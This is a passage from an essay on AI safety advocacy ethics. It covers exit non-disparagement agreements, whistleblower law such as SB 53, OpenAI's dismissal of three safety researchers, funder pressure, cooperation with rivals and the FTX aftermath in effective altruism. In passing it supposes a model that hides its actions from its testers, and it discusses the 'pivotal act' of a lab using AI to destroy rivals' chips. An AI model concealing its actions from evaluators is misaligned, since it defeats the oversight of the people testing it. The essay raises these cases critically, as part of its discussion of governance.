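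Some former employees were slow to speak for an innocent reason. One said that OpenAI's email allowed him to criticise the company but not to reveal that he had ever been forbidden to do so. He had to ask for permission to reveal that, and the company gave it, but a more timid person might not have asked.

A former employee who had signed one of the agreements thought readers were worrying too much about officials and evaluators. People in those jobs usually avoid criticising individual companies because they want to look impartial, so a promise not to criticise one may hardly constrain them. Another commenter replied that this makes a hidden agreement more serious, because if an evaluator criticises a company only in an emergency, the public needs to know about anything that might make them hesitate to do so.

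Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, disclosed her agreement in the discussion of the *Canaries* post. She did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting her decisions, and had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. In her experience, other pressures discouraged criticism more. Confidentiality agreements covered anything she had seen inside the company. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less willingly or making life harder for a critic's friends on the staff. And many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

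Banning non-disparagement clauses would leave all three pressures in place. Barnes liked a remedy that Christiano suggested in 2018. A company would mark some of its public statements and let employees anonymously attach public corrections to them. A promise to pause development at a certain level of danger would be a good statement to mark.

Before accepting a job, advocates can protect themselves by asking to see, along with the offer, any papers they would be asked to sign on leaving. Once employed, they can post a dated notice each year saying that they have signed no agreement they are forbidden to mention, and take it down if that changes.

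### "A Right to Warn" and the law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Nanda, and six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Staff could disclose this information themselves, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

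They asked companies to accept four principles. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned parts of them into law.

| What the letter asked for | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No contract that forbids criticism about risk, and no use of vested pay to punish it | Bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to act | Freedom to criticise in public |
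| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported, and brief directors every quarter | The independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Nothing directly | A law can hardly create a culture |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and inside the company | Protection for going public |

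SB 53 improves on older whistleblower laws because it protects reports of a serious danger even when the company has broken no rule. But the danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations.

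Federal law offers less protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to stop people from reporting suspected securities violations to it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's exit agreements had broken this rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover contractors and former employees, and no contract could waive its protections. Until Congress passes a similar law, employees' rights depend heavily on which state they work in.

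The letter's fourth principle is the most controversial because it would let employees publish confidential information. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing more than necessary, and that employees should first try their company's anonymous process once it has an adequate one. But they did not say how anyone would know that the process had failed. A company could investigate a complaint for a year and insist throughout that the process was working. A deadline would help. For example, if the board has not given a substantive answer within 60 days, the employee could go to a regulator or an outside expert.

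### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation had found the three mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

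On 8 October the three published a letter denying this, addressed to OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, of which Christiano is a member. They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

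OpenAI replied on X the following day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

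Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may be allowed to talk to an evaluator but not to tell it everything, and even if he removes the details he considers sensitive, he may still break a rule that someone else must approve the result. But OpenAI did not say publicly which policy each of the three had violated or what they had shared. Its old board had been just as vague about why it fired Altman, and most of the staff rejected that decision. An employer has better reasons for discretion about junior staff than about a chief executive, since publishing details could harm them and invite a lawsuit. But here the three had already made the dispute public.

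METR knows what it received, but it depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrelling with them. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's detailed report on the breach in late August is a partial exception, but METR could write it only because OpenAI gave its staff access.

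This is an unusual whistleblowing case because the researchers say they were doing their ordinary work and don't claim to have broken the rules to reveal a hidden danger. If so, the dispute is about how much OpenAI had authorised them to share and has little to do with a duty to warn. SB 53 would help them little on that point, since an outside evaluator is not among the recipients the law lists.

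An employee owes some loyalty to a company's procedures, because companies have legitimate secrets and one person's judgment about what is safe to release can be wrong. That obligation is strongest when the rule is clear beforehand and someone independent can hear objections. It is weaker when the people accused of ignoring a danger also control the complaints process, or when the harm will happen before the process finishes. Suppose a researcher finds that a model due for release in three days hides its actions from its testers, and that executives have kept this from the board. The researcher should tell the safety committee immediately, and go to the attorney general if the committee won't act in time. Publishing the test results might be justified after that, but publishing instructions for evading the company's security would not, because the public can understand the warning without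 those instructions.

Companies can prevent much of this confusion. Before an evaluation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may share. They could also agree in writing that nobody will be punished for answering the evaluator's questions in good faith. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to compare the three researchers' messages with the policies in force at the time, and publish the conclusion without the confidential details. The remaining staff would then know what they are allowed to say to the next evaluator.

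### Criticising a funder

A funder can discourage criticism without a contract that forbids it, because grants end and the grantee has to apply again. The danger is greatest where one funder is much larger than the rest, as Coefficient Giving is in AI safety.

There is some testimony that fear of losing funding affects what people say, even when no donor has made a threat. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote that senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing a paper critical of existential risk research, some because they feared their institutions would lose money from effective altruist donors.

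In a forum discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) more broadly of favouring grantees who seemed unlikely to embarrass it or its main donor. He thought it would never say so, and people who missed the hint would get less money. He also thought criticising OpenAI had become safe after the fight over Altman, but criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for someone who said outright that the company was harming the world. Another participant, who was more tolerant of political caution, said the foundation had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI plainly to policymakers. They admitted that the foundation would probably have called the messengers too inexperienced, and that it might sometimes have been right.

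Habryka had a grievance, since his own organisation could no longer get the foundation's money. He also doubted that Redwood Research could get a grant if it applied then, though he said he was quite uncertain, and it has since received a large one. Transformer, which Coefficient mainly funds, has reported on the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's fellows aroused in Washington, but it is hard to find a major grantee that regularly criticises Coefficient itself. This could mean that grantees are afraid, or that the foundation mostly funds people who already agree with it. Either would leave the public with fewer critics, but grantees would be hiding their opinions only if they were afraid.

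Most of the existing evidence is personal testimony. A better test would compare what organisations said about Coefficient before and after it funded them, and what similar organisations said after it turned them down, but its grants database lists only successful applicants. An anonymous survey would be easier. Coefficient could pay an independent organisation to ask grantees and rejected applicants whether they had held back criticism in the past year, and to publish the answers.

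Coefficient could also make criticism less risky for grantees by giving longer grants and promising a final year of funding to any organisation it drops, so that staff don't fear losing their salaries within months of an argument. Grantees can help by raising money elsewhere, although this protects them only if the donors are independent of one another. A group that replaces half its Coefficient money with gifts from Anthropic's founders may feel less free to criticise Anthropic, even if it feels freer to criticise Coefficient.

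## Cooperation with rivals and people who hold other values

A grantee who criticises Coefficient wants the foundation to keep supporting them despite the disagreement. People outside the AI safety movement want similar treatment from advocates. They include researchers who study biased algorithms, programmers who publish their models for anyone to use, investors who want faster progress, and politicians of both parties. An advocate who is sure that AI could kill everyone may see little reason to help these people or even stay out of their way.

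Cooperation concerns how advocates treat other people's projects, and includes not sabotaging a rival's work, sharing credit, and bargaining. Pluralism means accepting that people with other values should have a say in how AI turns out, even if they choose something the advocate dislikes. It is possible to practise one without the other. A company could cooperate by sharing its security research with competitors while still planning to decide alone what a superintelligent AI should do. A campaigner could accept the result of every vote and never do an opponent a favour.

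### How one member's conduct affects the rest

Stefan Schubert, Ben Garfinkel and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Considering Considerateness* (2017) that communities of people trying to do good should be exceptionally considerate. Outsiders judge a community by the members they meet, so each member's behaviour changes how people treat all the others.

Suppose an advocate misleads a Senate aide, who then becomes two percentage points less likely to meet each of the next 100 advocates who ask. Other advocates lose two meetings on average, in addition to any the first advocate loses. An advocate who considers only personal losses will therefore be too careless. This is less of a concern for someone who doesn't belong to a movement, because few people would blame others for that person's bad behavior.

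Funders reward groups that can show results, which makes sharing credit harder. If a bill passes only because a safety group and a trade union both backed it, each can truthfully tell its donors that the bill would have failed without its support. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends evaluating such "coupled" actors as a single agent when assigning credit. Donors would then credit the two groups jointly for passing one law.

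### When helping an opponent pays

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, illustrates the problem with two computer clubs in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. The clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at the same university fair. If a club helps organise the fair, its work brings each club 10 new members. If it works on its own booth instead, it gains 15 members and its rival gains none from that work. Each club thinks the other does harm, so it counts every member its rival gains as a loss of half a member.

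| | Vi club helps organise | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps organise | 10 points each | Emacs −2.5, Vi 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | Emacs 20, Vi −2.5 | 7.5 points each |

Each club scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other club does. But if both do this, they score 7.5 each instead of the 10 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

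The clubs have a reason to help each other if the fair will happen again. Suppose each club stops helping for good once the other lets it down, and p is the chance of another fair each year. Continued cooperation is worth 10/(1 − p) points in total, while letting the other club down is worth 20 + 7.5p/(1 − p). Cooperation is better only if p is above 80%.

This result is awkward for AI safety advocates. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years may think few rounds are left, and so have little to lose by betraying a rival. Rivals who have read the same forecasts have reason to be wary. Smaller and more frequent exchanges would help. If two groups have a 50% chance of still dealing with each other in a year, they have about a 94% chance of still doing so in a month.

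Tomasik recommends helping people with other values when you can benefit them a lot while giving up little yourself, and stopping if they turn against you. He also warns not to work against people in secret, since one slip could ruin your reputation. An advocate who won't cooperate should at least be open about it. Tomasik adds that people who feel certain of their values would probably hold different ones if they had different genes and had grown up in different circumstances, and that they may still change their minds.

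He thinks the advice applies more strongly when the other side is more powerful. That makes sense as strategy, but it gives advocates little reason to be kind to a small civil rights group that can't help or hurt them. Pluralism protects such groups better, because their claim to a say doesn't depend on what they can offer.

### Moral trade

People with opposed values can sometimes both gain by cooperating. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles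 the good she does for animals.

Trade can work even when two people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both like the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

The deal can still work if the donors disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each donor believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then thinks the two opposing donations together are worth $500 to their own cause, because the other side's $1,000 cancels only half of theirs. Both should still prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

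In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First, which supports AI safety, spent heavily to help Alex Bores win, and the pro-industry group Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. According to Leicht, Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won anyway. Both groups could have stayed out of the race and spent the money on something they both valued, such as protecting hospitals from hackers.

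Such a deal would have been hard to make, because a group could announce a huge campaign it never meant to run and then demand something for cancelling it. Tomasik notes that it is often hard to tell a real concession from something the other side was going to do anyway. The groups were also fighting over more than the seat itself. Leicht expects political operatives to argue that they had to stop Leading the Future from gaining a reputation for destroying candidates its donors disliked.

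Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that two groups competing for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a race to build superintelligence, and the race wastes a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 40% of the original prize if they race, but would get 50% if they agreed to split it evenly instead. A company that is sure of winning has no reason to accept an even split, so agreements are easier to reach while the outcome is in doubt.

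### Acting alone and asking for consent

Two companies could both gain from dividing control of AI between them, while nearly everyone else might lose. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has worked on extinction risk for over a decade, has written about the people outside such deals. He contrasts doing as much good as possible on your own with respecting other people's boundaries and getting their consent.

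*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) criticises plans for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by one institution that makes the world safe from AI. The standard example is a laboratory that uses its AI to destroy everyone else's advanced chips. Critch argues that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten its competitors into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good. A chief executive might reasonably wonder whether those employees would one day use the AI against the company.

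He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. For example, several states and companies might build and install devices that can shut down computers running rogue AI agents. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

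Yudkowsky's questions show that involving many institutions doesn't guarantee consent, since twenty governments could impose a monitoring system on the rest. But a shared process gives more people a chance to refuse or correct a mistake before the system is finished, whereas a laboratory that acts alone has to get everything right the first time.

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023), Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, but he still wanted democratic processes to decide how people use AI and how much risk is acceptable. He was reluctant to impose his own view beyond arguing for it in good faith.

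### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers mostly study harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Some of them accuse safety advocates of drawing attention and money away from this work. The dispute grew more bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) notes that the letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures but also deeply felt criticism from people who work on AI policy. It describes the result as the start of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

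Critch thinks safety advocates make this worse when they dismiss others as "near termist". In his view, unfairness and unemployment weaken a society's ability to act together, and a society needs that ability to survive more powerful AI. He wants advocates to treat these problems as part of safety.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that adopting the whole programme of AI ethics could hurt AI safety in the same way that taking up other left-wing causes hurt climate policy. Climate activists took up so many of these causes that persuadable Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked. But the essay also says that climate policy appealed to the left because it relied on regulation and international agreements. AI safety policy relies on them too, so avoiding other causes would remove only part of the problem.

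Advocates can work with ethics researchers on particular measures without adopting their whole programme. Ord gives the example of a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism for different reasons. Whistleblower protection could bring people together in the same way, because it could help both an employee who finds that a medical model works badly for black patients and one who finds that a model hides its actions from testers. California's SB 53 added protection mainly for the second kind of report, so safety advocates who want allies could campaign to extend that protection to the first.

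In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried a broader appeal with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Its introduction mentions lost jobs, freedom and dignity as well as extinction. As O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures for the statement.

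The statement is pluralist as well as cooperative, because scientists could not lift the ban without public support. But it doesn't specify how anyone would measure that support, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else. Signers also give up very little. Bannon and Rice could both sign without agreeing on who should enforce a ban, and a real coalition would probably start to argue over that question.

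### Open-source developers

Open-source developers publish models that anyone can download and change. They argue that this spreads power and lets outsiders study the technology. Many safety advocates worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public.

Each side can accuse the other of acting without consent. A rule against publishing models takes a tool away from people who never agreed to the rule, while a developer who publishes a dangerous model exposes everyone to a risk they never accepted. Pluralism therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, but it suggests that neither developers nor safety groups should decide alone.

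California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that safety groups helped sponsor, shows how safety advocates and open-source developers can bargain. An early version required developers to be able to shut down their models, which open-source developers said was impossible once other people had copies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Many open-source developers still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The change was worth making anyway, because it removed a requirement that open-source developers could not have met.

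Personal hostility has made such bargaining harder. Critch recalled that between about 2015 and 2020, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading supporter of open models. He blamed them for lowering the quality of the debate around LeCun and regretted not objecting sooner. Critch gives no examples, and LeCun is responsible for his own arguments, but insults rarely lead people to reconsider their views.

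### People who want faster progress

Some opponents of AI safety want companies to build more powerful AI as quickly as possible. Others doubt that AI will change the world very fast, so they see less need for emergency measures. Advocates have had more success with the doubters.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses humans. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. That July, people from both sides attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the two groups together and drafted a joint essay,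 which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides thought that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should accept independent audits. Both thought a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. The *AI 2027* group also agreed that AI spreading through the economy is generally good, a view that people who want faster progress would welcome.

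The two sides still disagreed about a great deal. The three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides wrongly expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By late 2026, AI systems had already solved several famous open problems in mathematics, but the case for audits didn't depend on that forecast.

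The two sides cooperated without having to stop arguing. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims and thanks them for the effort they put into debating. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint essay avoided that difficulty by looking for policies that make sense under either view.

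Bargaining with the industry has gone worse. In 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given CAISI more money. In return, the industry would have got the federal override of many state AI laws that it had long wanted. Leicht reports that prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements omitted the bill's safety benefits, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

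The groups had a respectable reason to refuse. Unions and child safety campaigners had helped them defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and supporting the new bill would have betrayed those allies by trading away their protections. But the groups could have opposed the draft while admitting that parts of it would make AI safer. Leicht worries, with good reason given those advertisements, that other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises.

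### Republicans and Democrats

Some people in AI safety think the movement lost Republicans' trust by working too closely with the Biden administration. They say advocates settled for an executive order, which needs no votes from the other party, because Congress was slow. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 advocates could still present the subject to conservatives as national security and to liberals as control of big tech. Since then, AI safety has become known as Biden-era regulation.

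Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order is weak evidence for this, because he also revoked many of Biden's orders on other subjects. Advocates had also worked with Republicans, two of whom had Horizon fellows in their offices in 2023. Many Republicans later supported AI regulation. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, 17 Republican governors signed a letter against it, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley was one of the first to oppose it, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

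The executive order probably reduced the Trump administration's goodwill toward advocates but did little lasting damage to their standing with other Republicans. Prominent issues may divide the parties whatever advocates do, but advocates can reduce the risk by endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. This would have slowed them down in 2023, but a law is harder for the next president to undo than an executive order.

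Leicht's remedy is a wider range of safety organisations, so that a populist Democrat and a conservative security hawk can each hear the case from someone they trust. This would be more pluralist than a single movement with one approved message, provided the organisations are independent and name their main donors. Each organisation should also be willing to let either party read what it tells the other.

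### Silence and exploitation

People who value good relations with a company may overlook its misconduct. In May 2023, Critch thought the world was criticising OpenAI too much. He argued that people attacked it more than other companies because it said and released more, and that this taught its competitors to be secretive. He also said OpenAI had behaved much as its public statements had led him to expect. At the time, OpenAI was requiring departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret.

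Critch couldn't have known that, and he wasn't asking anyone to be silent. In the same essay, he said the government should probably ban Microsoft from training large AI models. His point about openness is sound, since a company that publishes an embarrassing test result shouldn't fare worse than one that never ran the test. But the favourable view of OpenAI depended partly on the silence of people who had signed its agreements. Considerate advocates can avoid insults and check their facts with a company before publishing, but they should still publish.

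Cooperative people also risk being exploited. Tomasik cites Obama's attempts to compromise with congressional Republicans, and thinks Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing back. He advises trying cooperation first and fighting if it keeps failing. This is harder between movements than between two people, because a movement has no leader who can make a promise for everyone. An advocate who stops working with all open-source developers because one was abusive online punishes people who did nothing wrong. It is fairer to make agreements with particular organisations and to stop helping only those that break them.

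Others can take advantage of generosity toward rivals, as OpenAI's charter shows. The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it, and gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. A rival could exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI stop competing, and OpenAI could avoid its obligation by deciding that the rival didn't care enough about safety. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could judge whether the conditions had been met. OpenAI would also have less to fear from keeping the promise if its rivals had made the same one.

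## Investigations, bans and reforms inside the community

OpenAI's charter names no outside evaluator, and neither do most of the other rules proposed for advocates. Effective altruism has done more than the rest of the field to set up ways to investigate and punish misconduct. Since 2022 its organisations have hired law firms to investigate their own leaders, banned people from events and rewritten their policies. The movement's record gives some idea of how well AI safety advocates can police one another.

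### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried's colleagues tried to remove him more than four years before FTX collapsed. In April 2018, four executives of Alameda Research, his trading firm, confronted him in Berkeley. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, they had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out if he resigned, but he refused. All four then left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

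One of the executives, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, had previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's sources, she and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, about dishonesty, relationships with subordinates and a broken promise to share ownership of the firm. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said MacAskill treated the dispute as one person's word against another's, even though the other long-standing effective altruists there had left over the same concerns. Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay, whom some of the movement's leaders distrusted because of earlier disputes at the Centre.

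The warnings may have had some effect. Leaders debated whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the Centre's board. He left in 2019, but the Centre did not tell TIME why. In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Musk, who was buying Twitter, and answered "Very much so!" when Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee, points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand what it later did with customers' deposits. TIME also reported that none of them had warned of specific crimes. Blaming the movement's leaders for failing to predict the fraud would be unfair. But people need much less evidence to stop vouching for someone than to accuse them of a crime. MacAskill could have told Musk that several of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues considered him dishonest.

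Bankman-Fried's friendships also discouraged complaints. One person who warned others recalled him claiming that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his accusers. Another early employee said people kept quiet partly because they hoped to work for effective altruist organisations. There was nobody independent to complain to, because the people who received complaints were his friends and hoped he would give the movement a lot of money.

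### What the lawyers and the regulator examined

FTX's collapse threatened Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities, one British and one American. They were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Two of the trustees, MacAskill and Beckstead, also had roles at the FTX Foundation. They recused themselves from decisions about FTX after the collapse.

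Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the work, said his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and held dozens of interviews. Robinson (2024) reported in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000. Robinson took over the American charity in January 2023 and later became head of the Centre as well.

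In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew about the fraud. The charities published no other findings. They said publishing more could reveal what people had said in confidence and give up legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from use in court. Halperin confirmed that the summary was accurate.

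The published finding doesn't explain why the movement's leaders kept supporting a man whose colleagues had called him a liar. MacAskill and Beckstead had declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because the investigation was still under way, and MacAskill said he hoped to respond more fully afterwards. Postponing an answer because of an investigation is reasonable, but the charities never published what the investigators learned about the warnings.

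The charities also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They used money from FTX and from other donors who agreed to this use. The settlement helped repay FTX's creditors, but it was not a judgment on any trustee's conduct.

The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, had opened its own inquiry into Effective Ventures in December 2022. In May 2024 it reported that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and that it had found no improper conduct (Charity Commission, 2024). But it also found that the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, and that it was not always clear whether MacAskill and Beckstead were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Effective Ventures listed the inquiry's subjects as the risk to the charity's assets, the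 trustees' legal duties and how they ran the charity, so the regulator had no reason to decide whether the trustees should have promoted Bankman-Fried.

By October 2024, every trustee who had served on either board when FTX collapsed had left. Robinson gave a wide range of reasons, including burnout, a misconduct claim, and recusals that left some trustees with little to do, so the turnover is weak evidence of a thorough reckoning. Only Rebecca Kagan is known to have resigned in protest. She disagreed with how the board and the movement's leaders had acted before and after the collapse, and she called for an outside investigation with public results, as *We need an independent investigation* recounts.

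Robinson doubted that such an investigation would work. He argued that people with damaging information would talk only in confidence, so the investigator could publish little and would convince few sceptics. This is a serious problem, but a narrower inquiry could avoid much of it. An investigator could establish who received the 2018 warnings, what they did and whom they told, then publish a short chronology without naming the people who complained. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky could each agree in advance to let the investigator publish their own answers.

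### Reforms that organisations made

Before FTX collapsed, neither Effective Ventures charity had a chief executive, and volunteer boards made the main decisions for projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million. Some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. After the collapse, the charities hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and trustees had to declare any conflict of interest whenever they voted. Robinson thought trustees might be recusing themselves too often.

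The charities also began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Their screening tool relied mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it would probably have found little against Bankman-Fried in 2021. But they also gave more weight to judgments of a donor's character, which might have led them to give the Alameda complaints some weight. They kept a confidential list of people whose money they would refuse, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. As of October 2024, they had not returned any donation because of these checks. Robinson admitted that the checks would probably not have exposed the fraud, because that would have required an expert financial audit.

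For several months after the collapse, staff and trustees needed approval to comment publicly on FTX, because lawyers feared that careless remarks would help people suing the charities. The charities' lawyers also strongly advised against letting MacAskill publish his own account. The approval policy made accountability harder. Robinson was unsure whether it had been a mistake overall, but thought it had seriously damaged the community's ability to understand what had happened.

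Effective Ventures decided to break up and make each of its projects independent, so that a scandal or lawsuit at one would no longer endanger the rest. This should also free a project to speak when another project's lawyers want silence. But it means that someone banned by one organisation may still be welcome at another.

A separate project looked at reforms across the movement. Its main contributors were Julia Wise of the Centre's community health team, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly every reform proposal from the previous year on the movement's forum. The project took about two months of one person's time, according to *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023). The three regretted first calling it a "taskforce", which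 made it sound more official than it was.

| Proposal | Result by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Better advice on who should sit on boards | Sent to particular organisations, including two large ones already reviewing their boards |
| Conflict-of-interest guidance for grantmakers | Written |
| Lessons from organisations whose leaders had gone badly wrong | Collected from their staff and directors |
| A team to investigate organisations and vet donors | Left for others |
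| Someone other than the community health team to hear complaints about its bosses and funders | Left for others |
| A full investigation of the movement's links to FTX | Left for others |
| A code of conduct for leaders and major funders | Left for others; no clear way to enforce it |

The project finished the proposals that involved giving advice, but not the ones that required money or authority over powerful people. That is understandable for such a small effort, but Donald's employer could easily have paid for an investigation team, and the movement's leaders could have agreed to cooperate with one. Wise and colleagues suggested that other organisations could make leaders cooperate by refusing to work with anyone who did not accept such investigations.

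### How the community health team handles complaints

The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team is the closest thing the movement has to a standing complaints office. Wise, Low and Darnell write in *Contact people for the EA community* that anyone can report harassment, meanness or dishonesty to the team. It can talk to the accused, ban them from the Centre's events, or privately warn other groups and funders, but it very rarely warns the public.

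If the complainant agrees, a member of the team tells the accused about the complaint and asks for their side. Often the complainant doesn't agree, usually for fear of retaliation. In *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) gives a composite example of a man she calls Steve. Several people separately described him as intimidating or pushy, but none would let her reveal that they had spoken to her. She barred him from the Centre's conferences and told him she couldn't explain the details.

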